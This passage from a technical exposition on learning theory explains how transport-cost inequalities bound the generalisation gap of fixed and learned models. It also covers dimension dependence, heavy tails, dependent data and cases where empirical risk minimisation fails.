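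Without independence, the weights and $W_1(P, P_n)$ depend on the same sample, so the average of their product is not the product of their averages. Nguwi and Privault separate the two with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which requires the average of a squared Wasserstein distance. They take that from Fournier and Guillin's result for $W_2$, where the dimension starts to slow the rate above $d = 4$ instead of $d = 2$. This is why they assume that $d_{\mathrm{in}} + d_{\mathrm{out}}$ is at least 5. The resulting bound is

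$$\mathbb{E}\,|R - \hat R_n| \le \frac{\sqrt{(1 + C_4)\,C}}{n^{1/(d_{\mathrm{in}} + d_{\mathrm{out}})}},$$

where $C_4$ limits the average squared product of the norms, and $C$ is the constant from Fournier and Guillin.

In the simulated problem, $d_{\mathrm{in}} + d_{\mathrm{out}}$ is 101. Increasing the sample size from 250 to 5,000, the full range of the simulations, would lower this bound by 3%. Nguwi and Privault present no simulations based on this bound because it is not sharp. Their proof uses only the trained network's weight norms, and then allows for the worst function with the same Lipschitz constant. The proof does not show that gradient descent ever finds a network whose loss resembles the distance to the nearest training point.

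## Transport-cost inequalities and the deviation of a single fixed loss

For a model fixed in advance, the gap shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in every dimension, but the dimension can still enlarge the constant. An $L$-Lipschitz loss on a space of diameter $D$ has a range of at most $LD$, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap by $LD\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. This section uses the Euclidean norm unless stated otherwise, and in that norm the unit cube has $D = \sqrt d$. For Gaussian data, $D$ is infinite and the bound is useless. A transport-cost inequality replaces the diameter with a property of the data distribution, and for some distributions the resulting constant is the same in every dimension.

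### T1 and T2

A distribution $P$ satisfies T1 with constant $\tau$, written $T_1(\tau)$, if

$$W_1(Q, P) \le \sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)} \quad \text{for every distribution } Q.$$

It satisfies $T_2(\tau)$ if the same holds with $W_2$ in place of $W_1$. Since $W_1 \le W_2$, $T_2$ is the stronger property. Some papers write $2C$ for the constant written here as $\tau$.

The standard Gaussian distribution satisfies $T_2(2)$. Shifting it by $m$ moves all the mass a distance $|m|$, so $W_2 = |m|$, while the relative entropy is $m^2/2$. The two sides of the inequality are then equal, so no constant below 2 works.

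Gozlan and Léonard (2010), in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*, use Sanov's theorem to explain why relative entropy appears on the right-hand side of T1. By this theorem, the probability that a large sample of $n$ points from $P$ looks like a sample from $Q$ is roughly $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$. T1 therefore limits how far a sample can be from $P$ in transport distance at a given level of improbability. Since $\mathrm{KL}(P_n \,\|\, P)$ is infinite for continuous $P$, the useful choices of $Q$ are reweighted versions of $P$ rather than $P_n$.

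Every distribution on a bounded space satisfies T1. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event) by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Total variation is also a transport distance, equal to the smallest amount of mass that must move to turn one distribution into the other. In a space of diameter $D$ no mass moves further than $D$, so $W_1$ is at most $D$ times the total variation. Hence $W_1 \le D\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is T1 with $\tau = D^2/2$.

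### From T1 to a tail bound

Let $f(z) = \ell(w, z)$ be the loss of the fixed model, with risk $R = \mathbb{E}_P f$. The derivation starts from a variational formula for relative entropy:

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_P\, e^{u} = \sup_Q \bigl\{ \mathbb{E}_Q u - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \bigr\}.$$

The best $Q$ has density $e^u / \mathbb{E}_P e^u$ with respect to $P$, so it puts extra weight where $u$ is large. Now take $u = \lambda(R - f)$ with $\lambda > 0$. Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality gives the second line below, and T1 gives the third:

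$$\begin{aligned}
\ln \mathbb{E}_P\, e^{\lambda(R - f)} &= \sup_Q \bigl\{ \lambda(\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f) - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \bigr\} \\
&\le \sup_Q \bigl\{ \lambda L\, W_1(Q, P) - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \bigr\} \\
&\le \sup_{h \ge 0} \bigl\{ \lambda L \sqrt{\tau h} - h \bigr\} \;=\; \frac{\lambda^2 L^2 \tau}{4}.
\end{aligned}$$

The last supremum occurs at $h = \lambda^2L^2\tau/4$.

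The rest is Chernoff's bound, the same argument that gave Hoeffding's inequality its tail. Because the $n$ data points are independent, their exponential moments multiply, and Markov's inequality yields

$$\Pr\bigl(R - \hat R_n \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le \exp\Bigl(\frac{n\lambda^2L^2\tau}{4} - n\lambda\varepsilon\Bigr).$$

The best choice is $\lambda = 2\varepsilon/(\tau L^2)$, which leaves $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/(\tau L^2)}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

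$$R - \hat R_n \le L\sqrt{\frac{\tau \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, states the bound in this form. Under T2, Gao replaces $L$ with the root mean square of the loss's gradient and adds a term of order $1/n$. With $\tau = D^2/2$, the formula reduces to the Hoeffding bound for a loss of range $LD$. Gao quotes $\tau = 2D^2$ for bounded data, which is four times larger than necessary and doubles the bound.

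### What Marton, Talagrand, and Bobkov and Götze contributed

Katalin Marton found the link between transport and concentration in 1986, while working on problems in information theory. According to Gozlan and Léonard, analysts and probabilists did not notice for ten years. Her argument concerns sets instead of functions. Let $A$ have probability at least 1/2, and let $B$ be the set of points further than $r$ from $A$. Write $P_A$ and $P_B$ for $P$ conditioned on each set. Any plan that carries $P_A$ to $P_B$ moves all its mass at least $r$. The relative entropy of $P_A$ with respect to $P$ is $\ln(1/P(A))$, and likewise for $B$, so the triangle inequality and T1 give

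$$r \le W_1(P_A, P) + W_1(P, P_B) \le \sqrt{\tau \ln 2} + \sqrt{\tau \ln(1/P(B))}.$$

Solving for $P(B)$ gives $P(B) \le e^{-(r - r_0)^2/\tau}$ for $r \ge r_0 = \sqrt{\tau \ln 2}$. Almost all of the mass therefore lies within a few multiples of $\sqrt\tau$ of any set that holds half of it.

Michel Talagrand introduced T2 in 1996 and proved it for Gaussian distributions with the sharp constant 2. He also found that it carries over to products of distributions with the same constant, which is why the constants below do not depend on the dimension.

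Sergey Bobkov and Friedrich Götze proved in 1999 that the exponential moment bound is equivalent to T1. To see why, suppose that $\ln \mathbb{E}_P e^{\lambda(f - \mathbb{E}_P f)} \le \lambda^2\tau/4$ for every 1-Lipschitz $f$ and every $\lambda > 0$. The variational formula then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q f - \mathbb{E}_P f \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\tau}{4},$$

and the best $\lambda$ turns the right-hand side into $\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$. Taking the supremum over $f$ recovers T1.

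Assuming $T_1$ is therefore the same as assuming that every Lipschitz loss has Gaussian tails with a common constant. Gozlan and Léonard prove a version for samples. If $P$ has finite exponential moments of every order and the tail bound $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/\tau}$ holds for all 1-Lipschitz losses in the limit of large $n$, then $P$ satisfies $T_1(\tau)$, and the bound holds at every $n$. Improving the constant requires using more about the loss than that it is Lipschitz.

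*From Generalisation Error to Transportation-cost Inequalities and Back* (Esposito and Gastpar, 2022) follows the same reasoning in learning theory. For a model that depends on the sample, it bounds the average gap by $L\sqrt{\tau I/n}$, where $I$ is the mutual information between sample and model, a measure of how much the model reveals about the data.

### Independent samples and independent coordinates

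The $n$ data points are independent of one another, and the $d$ coordinates of a single data point may be as well. If $P$ satisfies $T_1(\tau)$, then the whole sample satisfies $T_1(n\tau)$, with distances added over the data points. The constant grows with $n$, but the empirical risk is $L/n$-Lipschitz in that distance, so $(L/n)^2 \cdot n\tau = L^2\tau/n$ still shrinks as $n$ grows.

There is no such division by $d$ here, so it matters how the coordinates affect $\tau$. Suppose $P$ has $d$ independent coordinates, each satisfying a transport-cost inequality with constant $\tau_1$. For any $Q$, the relative entropy of $Q$ with respect to $P$ is the sum $h_1 + \dots + h_d$, where $h_i$ is the average relative entropy of coordinate $i$ given the earlier coordinates. We can also build a transport plan between $P$ and $Q$ one coordinate at a time.

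Under T2, the mean squared distance moved in coordinate $i$ is at most $\tau_1 h_i$. Squared Euclidean distances add over coordinates, so

$$W_2^2(Q, P) \le \tau_1(h_1 + \dots + h_d) = \tau_1\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P),$$

and the constant for $d$ coordinates is the constant for one. Under T1, we know only that the mean distance moved in coordinate $i$ is at most $\sqrt{\tau_1 h_i}$. The Euclidean distance is at most the sum of the coordinate distances, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

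$$W_1(Q, P) \le \sum_{i=1}^d \sqrt{\tau_1 h_i} \le \sqrt{d\,\tau_1\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)}.$$

This is $T_1(d\tau_1)$, a factor $d$ worse.

For some distributions the constant $\tau$ must grow with $d$. Let each coordinate be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $f$ be the Euclidean distance to the set of points with at most $d/2$ ones. A point with $d/2+k$ ones, where $k>0$, is at distance $\sqrt k$ from that set. Such a $k$ is typically of order $\sqrt d$, so $f$ varies by about $d^{1/4}$, and for large $d$ its variance is about $0.115\sqrt d$. Expanding the exponential moment bound for small $\lambda$ shows that $T_1(\tau)$ implies that every 1-Lipschitz function has variance at most $\tau/2$. Hence $\tau$ must be at least about $0.23\sqrt d$. The factor $d$ from the general argument may still be larger than necessary here.

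Gozlan (2008), in *A characterization of dimension free concentration in terms of transportation inequalities*, proved that T2 is exactly the condition that rules this out. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of one coordinate, with finite second moment, and let $\mu^d$ be the distribution of $d$ independent copies. Then $\mu$ satisfies $T_2(\tau)$ if and only if there are constants $b$ and $r_0$, the same for every $d$, such that

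$$\mu^d\bigl(\text{points further than } r \text{ from } A\bigr) \le b\,e^{-(r - r_0)^2/\tau}$$

for all $r \ge r_0$ and all sets $A$ with $\mu^d(A) \ge 1/2$. Results on neural networks often assume dimension-free concentration of a similar kind under the name of isoperimetry.

T2 implies dimension-free concentration by the product rule for T2 and Marton's argument. To prove the converse, Gozlan considers the $W_2$ distance between $\mu$ and the empirical measure of $d$ draws. This distance is a $1/\sqrt d$-Lipschitz function of the draws and tends to zero as $d$ grows, so dimension-free concentration implies that it exceeds $u$ with probability at most about $e^{-du^2/\tau}$. The lower bound in Sanov's theorem shows that the same probability is at least about $e^{-dh}$, where $h$ is the smallest relative entropy of any distribution further than $u$ from $\mu$. Both bounds can hold for large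 $d$ only if $h \ge u^2/\tau$, which is T2.

### A cube with 3,072 coordinates

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $d = 3{,}072$ values. Suppose these values are independent and uniform on $[0, 1]$, ignore the label, and take $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

The diameter of the cube gives $\tau = d/2 = 1{,}536$. To find a T2 constant, we can use the standard Gaussian distribution function, which maps a standard Gaussian variable to a uniform one and has slope at most $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Djellout, Guillin and Wu (2004), in *Transportation cost-information inequalities and applications to random dynamical systems and diffusions*, show that a map with slope at most $\alpha$ multiplies $\tau$ by at most $\alpha^2$. A uniform coordinate therefore satisfies T2 with $\tau = 2/(2\pi) = 1/\pi$, and so does the whole cube.

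| Property used | $\tau$ | Bound on $R - \hat R_n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter of the cube | 1,536 | $0.38\,L$ |
| T1 for each independent coordinate | 978 | $0.30\,L$ |
| T2 for each independent coordinate | 0.32 | $0.0054\,L$ |

To match the last row, the diameter bound would need about 240 million images.

Real pixels are not independent, so these figures do not apply to photographs. If all the pixels in an image shared a single uniform value, the first principal direction would carry all the variation and $\tau$ would be at least $d/6 = 512$. Milder dependence can also make $\tau$ large. If average brightness varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.1, then $\sqrt d$ times the average brightness is a 1-Lipschitz function with variance 31, so $\tau$ is at least 61 and the bound is at least $0.075\,L$.

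The constant can also be small without independence. Gozlan and Léonard show that a density $e^{-V}$ satisfies $T_2(2/\kappa)$ if the second derivative of $V$ is at least $\kappa > 0$ in every direction. For correlated Gaussian data, this gives $\tau$ equal to twice the largest variance in any direction, whatever the dimension. The result of Djellout and colleagues on maps implies that data generated from Gaussian noise by a function with Lipschitz constant $\alpha$ satisfy $T_2(2\alpha^2)$, whatever the output dimension.

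Even with independent pixels, the advantage of T2 depends on the loss. It is greatest for losses whose range is large compared with $L$, including unbounded ones. A loss equal to the value of the first pixel has $L = 1$ and range 1, and Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.0068, only slightly worse than the 0.0054 from T2. The distance from an image to the all-black image also has $L = 1$, but its range is 55. For this loss Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.38, while T2 still gives 0.0054. The actual fluctuation at this confidence level is about 0.0027, half the T2 bound.

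### Heavy tails

Djellout and colleagues proved that T1 holds for some finite $\tau$ exactly when $\mathbb{E}\,e^{a|z|^2}$ is finite for some $a > 0$. The condition is necessary because T1 forces every 1-Lipschitz function to have Gaussian tails, and the distance to a fixed point is 1-Lipschitz. Data with exponential or power-law tails therefore fail T1 for every $\tau$.

To prove that the condition is sufficient, Djellout and colleagues compare two independent data points $z$ and $z'$. The exponential moment of $f(z) - f(z')$ depends only on its even powers, which a Lipschitz condition bounds by powers of $|z - z'|$. Gozlan and Léonard use the same idea to get an explicit constant. If $M = \mathbb{E}\,e^{b^2|z - z'|^2/2}$ is finite, T1 holds with

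$$\tau = \frac{2}{b^2}\,(1 + 2\ln M).$$

The formula is of little use in high dimensions. For a standard Gaussian distribution with 3,072 coordinates, even the best $b$ gives a constant of about 12,600, while the true constant is 2. The formula is loose because it allows a Lipschitz function to vary by as much as the distance between independent data points, which is large in high dimensions.

With heavier tails, the $n^{-1/2}$ rate can still hold, but with a worse dependence on $\delta$. Bobkov and Duggal (2025), in *Weighted CKP Inequalities Involving Rényi Divergence Powers*, study transport inequalities that replace relative entropy with a larger divergence, such as the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P[(dQ/dP)^2] - 1$. The inequality $W_1(Q, P) \le K\sqrt{\chi^2(Q\|P)}$ holds for some finite $K$ whenever the data have a finite second moment. For a single function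 $f$, the best constant in the corresponding inequality is the standard deviation of $f$, so the $W_1$ inequality holds with constant $K$ exactly when every 1-Lipschitz function has variance at most $K^2$.

Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the gap by $LK/\sqrt{n\delta}$, which contains $1/\sqrt\delta$ in place of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$. As $\delta$ falls from 0.01 to $10^{-6}$, $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ rises from 2.1 to 3.7, while $1/\sqrt\delta$ rises from 10 to 1,000. For data with exponential tails, the dependence on $\delta$ falls between these two. Bobkov and Duggal describe a result of Bolley and Villani for such data, which bounds $W_1$ by a multiple of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} + \mathrm{KL}$.

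### Data in separate pieces

T2 can fail for bounded data too. Otto and Villani proved that $T_2(\tau)$ implies a Poincaré inequality,

$$\mathrm{Var}_P(f) \le \frac{\tau}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_P\,|\nabla f|^2$$

for smooth functions $f$. Suppose that the support of $P$ consists of two pieces with a gap between them. Djellout and colleagues take a smooth $f$ that equals 1 on one piece and 0 on the other, and changes only inside the gap. Its gradient is zero wherever there are data, so the right-hand side is zero, but its variance is positive. No finite $\tau$ can satisfy the inequality.

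This excludes ordinary classification data, because the sample space includes the label, and a label that is either 0 or 1 splits the support into two separate slices whatever the inputs are. Digital images are also excluded, because stored pixel values take only finitely many levels.

The failure of T2 for rounded data need not weaken the bound much. Suppose each uniform pixel in the earlier example is rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/255. Rounding moves an image by at most $\sqrt d/510$, or 0.11, so it changes the loss by at most $0.11\,L$. We can apply T2 to the loss on the unrounded images and Hoeffding's inequality to the change in loss, allowing each a failure probability of 0.005. The bound on the gap then rises from $0.0054\,L$ to $0.0074\,L$.

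Distant clusters are more serious, because they enlarge the T1 constant as well. If $P$ puts half its mass on each of two points a distance $s$ apart, the distance to the first point has variance $s^2/4$, which forces $\tau \ge s^2/2$. The diameter bound gives the same value, so the constant is exactly $s^2/2$. It reflects real uncertainty, because a loss may differ by $Ls$ between the points and the share of the sample at each is random.

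Clusters do not bring back the dimension, however. Suppose that every cluster satisfies $T_1(\tau_0)$ and that no two are further apart than $s$ in $W_1$. The average of a 1-Lipschitz function then differs by at most $s$ from one cluster to another. Hoeffding's argument for bounded variables adds a factor of at most $e^{\lambda^2s^2/8}$ to the exponential moment within a cluster, $e^{\lambda^2\tau_0/4}$. By Bobkov and Götze's theorem, the mixture satisfies

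$$T_1\bigl(\tau_0 + s^2/2\bigr).$$

Suppose the data come from two equally likely Gaussian clusters with unit variance in every direction and centres 10 apart. The formula gives a T1 constant of $\tau = 52$ in any dimension, which is exact because the coordinate along the line between the centres has variance 26. The T2 constant must exceed 60,000 by the Poincaré inequality, because a function that rises from 0 to 1 across the middle of the gap has variance close to 1/4 but a gradient only where there is almost no mass. T1 is enough for a single fixed loss, and with 50,000 data points and $\delta = 0.01$ it gives a bound of $0.069\,L$. It therefore makes sense to use T1 for the mixture and T2 inside each cluster, where it can remove the dimension.

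Checking T2 for a given distribution can be difficult. A logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which bounds relative entropy by an average squared gradient, is sufficient. But Cattiaux and Guillin constructed a distribution on the line that satisfies T2 and does not satisfy a logarithmic Sobolev inequality. Bobkov and Duggal note that no one has yet fully characterised the distributions on $\mathbb{R}^n$ that satisfy T2.

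### Can the constant be estimated from data?

A sample can show that $\tau$ is large. Every 1-Lipschitz function has variance at most $\tau/2$, so $\tau$ is at least twice the largest variance in any direction, which we can estimate from the sample covariance matrix. Nonlinear functions, such as the distance to a cluster, may give larger lower bounds.

A sample cannot reliably rule out a large $\tau$. Suppose we start with the cube with uniform pixels and move one millionth of the probability to a single corner. A sample of 50,000 images has a 95% chance of containing no image from that corner, in which case it looks exactly like a sample from the original distribution. We then apply T1 to the modified distribution $P$, with $Q$ concentrated at the corner. The distance from $Q$ to $P$ is about 32, and the relative entropy is $\ln 10^6$, or 13.8, so $\tau$ must be at least $32^2/13.8$, or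 about 74, compared with at most 0.32 for the original distribution. If the data space is unbounded, the rare point can lie arbitrarily far away, and no sample can give a finite upper bound on $\tau$ that holds for all distributions.

The risk changes by at most about $0.00003\,L$ here, but the constant increases sharply because T1 controls the tail at every confidence level, including levels at which the rare point matters. A practitioner who wants a guarantee only at $\delta = 0.01$ may not need control at every level, but has to justify a smaller constant with an assumption about how the data arise. A known bound on the support always gives a constant, $D^2/2$, which depends on dimension through the diameter.

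### Dependent samples

The derivation multiplies the exponential moments of independent data points. For a time series, Djellout and colleagues replace independence with two conditions. Given the past, the next data point must satisfy $T_1(\tau)$, and its conditional distribution must not depend too strongly on the past. In the simplest case, changing the current point by a distance $s$ moves the distribution of the next one by at most $rs$ in $W_1$, for some $r < 1$. The tail for the average loss then becomes

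$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{n(1-r)^2\varepsilon^2}{\tau L^2}\Bigr),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the deviation from the expected average loss of the series.

In this formula, $\tau$ describes a single step. The long-run distribution of the series has a constant of up to $\tau/(1 - r^2)$, because the effects of past noise accumulate. The constant is exactly $\tau/(1 - r^2)$ when each value is $r$ times the previous one plus independent Gaussian noise. The bound, written with this long-run constant, is the same as for $n(1-r)/(1+r)$ independent data points. With $r = 0.9$, a series of 50,000 values gives the same bound as about 2,600 independent ones.

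Djellout and colleagues also prove a version that assumes a bound on the total effect of one data point on the expected future. It covers series whose dependence fades eventually but not at every step. If each step multiplies a vector by a matrix $A$ and then adds new noise, the one-step condition requires $A$ to shrink every vector, while the condition on the total effect requires only that all eigenvalues of $A$ have absolute value below 1. Earlier results of this kind used total variation and excluded such series when the noise was unbounded.

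The same theorem has a $T_2$ version, which also applies to the coordinates of one data point. If each coordinate satisfies $T_2(\tau)$ given the earlier ones, and the corresponding condition holds in $W_2$ with $r < 1$, the data point satisfies $T_2$ with constant $\tau/(1-r)^2$, whatever $d$ is. Weak dependence between pixels would therefore keep the constant independent of $d$, though at $r = 0.9$ it is $100\tau$. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often nearly equal, which pushes $r$ towards 1, and objects create dependence across the whole image.

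## From a fixed loss to a learned one: the size of the model class

The standard Gaussian distribution satisfies $T_2(2)$ in every dimension. For any fixed 1-Lipschitz loss and a million Gaussian data points, the risk therefore exceeds the empirical risk by more than 0.003 with probability at most 1%. Yet in 100 dimensions, the $W_1$ distance between the Gaussian and its empirical measure is more than 5.3 for every sample of that size. (The 5.3 comes from the volume count used for the cube, with Euclidean balls and the Gaussian's highest density.) This distance shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$. By duality, for each sample, some 1-Lipschitz loss has a gap of more than 5.3.

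They are compatible because T2 limits the share of samples that are bad for each loss, but every sample can still be bad for some loss. The nearest-training-point function is one such loss, with an empirical risk of zero and a risk above 5.3.

A theorem in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* (2019) shows exactly how much a transport-cost inequality implies about $W_1(P, P_n)$. A distribution satisfies $T_1(\tau)$ if and only if, for every $n$ and every $\lambda$,

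$$\ln \mathbb{E}\, e^{\lambda (W_1(P,P_n) - \mathbb{E} W_1(P,P_n))} \le \frac{\lambda^2 \tau}{4n}.$$

Hence $W_1(P, P_n)$ exceeds its mean by $t$ with probability at most $e^{-nt^2/\tau}$. For the Gaussian sample, $W_1$ is within about 0.003 of its mean almost every time, but that mean is above 5.3. Boissard and Le Gouic (2011), in *On the mean speed of convergence of empirical and occupation measures*, treat the mean and the fluctuation as separate problems, and T1 bounds only the fluctuation.

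A dimension-free bound for a learned model therefore needs a second restriction, which can limit the class of models that training chooses from or how strongly the training algorithm responds to the sample.

### Union bounds and covers

Suppose training chooses among $N$ models, each with a loss that is $L$-Lipschitz in the data. A union bound divides the failure probability $\delta$ among them, as in the earlier count of Lipschitz functions. Under $T_1(\tau)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class then satisfies

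$$R - \hat R_n \le L\sqrt{\frac{\tau \ln(N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The bound depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. In the Gaussian example, going from one model to a million raises the bound from 0.003 to 0.006.

Most classes are infinite, but a finite set of models can stand in for the rest. Let the parameters $w$ range over a ball of radius $B$ in $\mathbb{R}^p$, and let the loss also be $G$-Lipschitz in the parameters. At most $(3B/\eta)^p$ balls of radius $\eta \le B$ cover this set. Moving from $w$ to the nearest centre changes the risk and the empirical risk by at most $G\eta$ each. Applying the union bound to the centres and choosing $\eta = B/n$ gives, for all $w$ at once,

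$$R(w) - \hat R_n(w) \le \frac{2GB}{n} + L\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,(p\ln(3n) + \ln(1/\delta))}{n}}.$$

The bound is of order $L\sqrt{\tau(p\log n + \log(1/\delta))/n}$. The exponent of $n$ no longer depends on any dimension, because the argument covers the $p$-dimensional set of parameters rather than the space of all Lipschitz functions on the data. Gao uses covering numbers in the same way to go from one loss to a family of losses.

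This argument needs both Lipschitz conditions. The Lipschitz constant in the data controls how far the empirical risk at each centre can deviate from the true risk, while the constant in the parameters allows each centre to represent nearby parameters. For a network with more parameters than training points, $p/n$ exceeds 1 and the bound is usually useless.

### Linear models

For a linear model, $p = d$. As an example, let $d = 100$ and $n = 10^6$, with standard Gaussian data and the linear loss $\ell(w, x) = w \cdot x$, where $|w| \le 1$. The largest gap over the class is the distance between the sample mean and the true mean, about $\sqrt{d/n} = 0.01$. By contrast, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.87, and it would take $10^{200}$ data points to bring it down to 0.01. The covering bound gives about 0.055 at $\delta = 0.01$, which is roughly five times too large, but its dependence on $n$ and $d$ is nearly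 right.

We can often remove the $\sqrt d$ as well by using Rademacher complexity. Suppose that $|w| \le B$, that the inputs have length at most $r$, and that the loss changes by at most as much as the prediction $w \cdot x$ does. Let $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$ be independent random signs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{|w| \le B}\bigl(R(w) - \hat R_n(w)\bigr) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{|w| \le B}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,w\cdot x_i \;=\; \frac{2B}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i x_i\Bigr| \;\le\; \frac{2Br}{\sqrt n}.$$

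The first inequality combines two steps. Symmetrisation replaces the risk with the average loss on a second, independent sample. Swapping the $i$-th points of the two samples does not change their joint distribution, so we can attach a random sign to each difference in loss. Separating the two samples then gives the factor 2. The contraction lemma lets us replace the loss with the prediction. The equality holds because the best $w$ points in the direction of the signed sum. In the last step, the cross terms in the squared length of that sum average to zero, which leaves $\sum_i |x_i|^2 \le nr^2$.

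The dimension of the inputs does not appear in the bound. With $B = r = 1$ and a million data points, the average of the largest gap is at most 0.002, whether the inputs have 100 coordinates or a billion.

The bound can still depend on the dimension through $r$. A standard Gaussian vector in 100 dimensions has length about 10, and the bound (which holds with the root mean square length in place of $r$) becomes $2\sqrt{d/n}$, or 0.02. No algorithm can avoid this dependence. Yang and Yuan (2026), in *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation*, study the problem of choosing $w$ from a given set to maximise $w \cdot \mu$ when the data are Gaussian with unknown mean $\mu$. For the worst $\mu$, any method's average shortfall is at least 0.29 times a quantity called the Gaussian width, divided by $\sqrt n$. Choosing the best $w$ for the sample mean comes within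 a factor of 7 of this limit.

When $w$ ranges over the unit ball, the width is the average length of a centred Gaussian vector with the data's covariance, which is at most the square root of the total variance. For the standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the width is about 10. If the $i$-th coordinate has variance $1/i^2$, the width is at most 1.29 in any dimension. Both distributions have the same T2 constant, 2, because it depends only on the largest variance in any direction. The T2 constant determines the deviation of one linear loss, but the largest deviation among all of them is determined by the total variance.

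The choice of norm matters too. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, compare how many samples linear losses need at a fixed accuracy. The number does not depend on the dimension when the Euclidean norm limits the weights. It is of order $\log d$ if the absolute values of the weights must add up to at most 1, and of order $d$ if each weight only has to lie between $-1$ and $1$. (In each case, the data are bounded in the dual norm.)

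### When the empirical minimiser fails

A norm bound does not remove the dependence on dimension for every convex loss. In stochastic convex optimisation, the parameter vector $w$ ranges over the unit ball of $\mathbb{R}^p$, and for each data point the loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz in $w$. The setting requires no distance on the data. Known algorithms come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible risk using about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, whatever $p$ is. However, *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) shows that empirical risk minimisation, which returns any model with the lowest empirical risk, can need a number of samples proportional to $p$.

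His example starts with a set $W$ of at least $2^{p/6}$ unit vectors, any two of which have inner product at most 1/2. Each data point is a random subset $V$ of $W$ that contains each vector with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The loss is

$$\ell(w, V) = \max\Bigl\{\tfrac12,\; \max_{v \in V} v \cdot w\Bigr\}.$$

At the origin the loss is always 1/2, the lowest possible value. At a vector $v$ in $W$ it is 1 when $V$ contains $v$ and 1/2 otherwise, so the risk of $v$ is 3/4. But if none of the $n$ training subsets contains $v$, its empirical risk is 1/2, and empirical risk minimisation may return it. A given vector escapes all $n$ subsets with probability $2^{-n}$. When $n \le p/6$, the chance that none of the vectors escapes is at most

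$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{p/6}} \le e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

With six million parameters and a million samples, there is therefore at least a 63% chance that some empirical minimiser has a gap of 1/4. For any fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap here to 0.0008 at $\delta = 0.01$. Generalisation fails in this example for the same reason as it does for the nearest-training-point function, which is that the class contains a bad model for almost every training set.

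Feldman shows that the problem persists for a smooth version of this loss, with a gap of 1/128, and that adding a penalty on the absolute values of the parameters does not help. If the losses are convex and bounded but not Lipschitz in the parameters, empirical risk minimisation can fail at every sample size with only two parameters.

He also asked how the number of samples depends on the accuracy. A uniform bound needs about $p/\varepsilon^2$ samples, but for empirical risk minimisation he could prove only that order $p/\varepsilon + 1/\varepsilon^2$ is necessary. Carmon and colleagues proved that this number is also sufficient, up to a logarithm. If the losses lie between $-1$ and $1$ and

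$$n \ge \frac{3p\ln(40/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon} + \frac{40}{\varepsilon^2},$$

then with probability at least 3/4, every model whose empirical risk is within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best model $w^*$ has a risk within $40\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

The proof uses the convexity of the loss. Suppose the loss is smooth and $w^*$ lies inside the ball, so the gradient of the risk is zero there. The Bregman divergence

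$$D_z(w) = \ell(w, z) - \ell(w^*, z) - \nabla\ell(w^*, z)\cdot(w - w^*)$$

is how far the loss at $w$ lies above its tangent at $w^*$. It is never negative, it is at most 4, and its mean is exactly the excess risk $R(w) - R(w^*)$. Telling a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$ from one with probability $2\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ tosses, whereas telling $1/2 - \varepsilon$ from $1/2 + \varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$. For the same reason, a model with excess risk $2\varepsilon$ has an average divergence below $\varepsilon$ on the sample with probability at most $e^{-c\varepsilon n}$, for some constant $c$. A union bound over a cover of the ball then costs $p/\varepsilon$ samples. The tangent term adds only $1/\varepsilon^2$, because the average gradient at the single point $w^*$ has mean squared length at most $1/n$ in any dimension.

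In Feldman's example the origin is also an empirical minimiser, so an algorithm that happened to choose it would succeed. He left open whether a unique minimiser could fail with $p$ proportional to $n$. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) constructs such a problem with $p = 6n$. With probability at least 1/2, every model whose empirical risk is within order $n^{-3/2}$ of the minimum has an excess risk bounded away from zero, so any algorithm that reduces the training loss this far will overfit.

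In *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables*, Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues (2026) study the case without convexity. They place a small tent-shaped bump around each of exponentially many well-separated models and make one bump appear slightly more or less often than the others. Any algorithm needs order $p/\varepsilon^2$ samples to find that bump. The table gives orders of magnitude for $p = 10^6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, omitting constants and logarithms.

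| Goal | Convex losses | Any Lipschitz losses |
|---|---|---|
| Every model has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ | $p/\varepsilon^2 = 10^{10}$ | $10^{10}$ |
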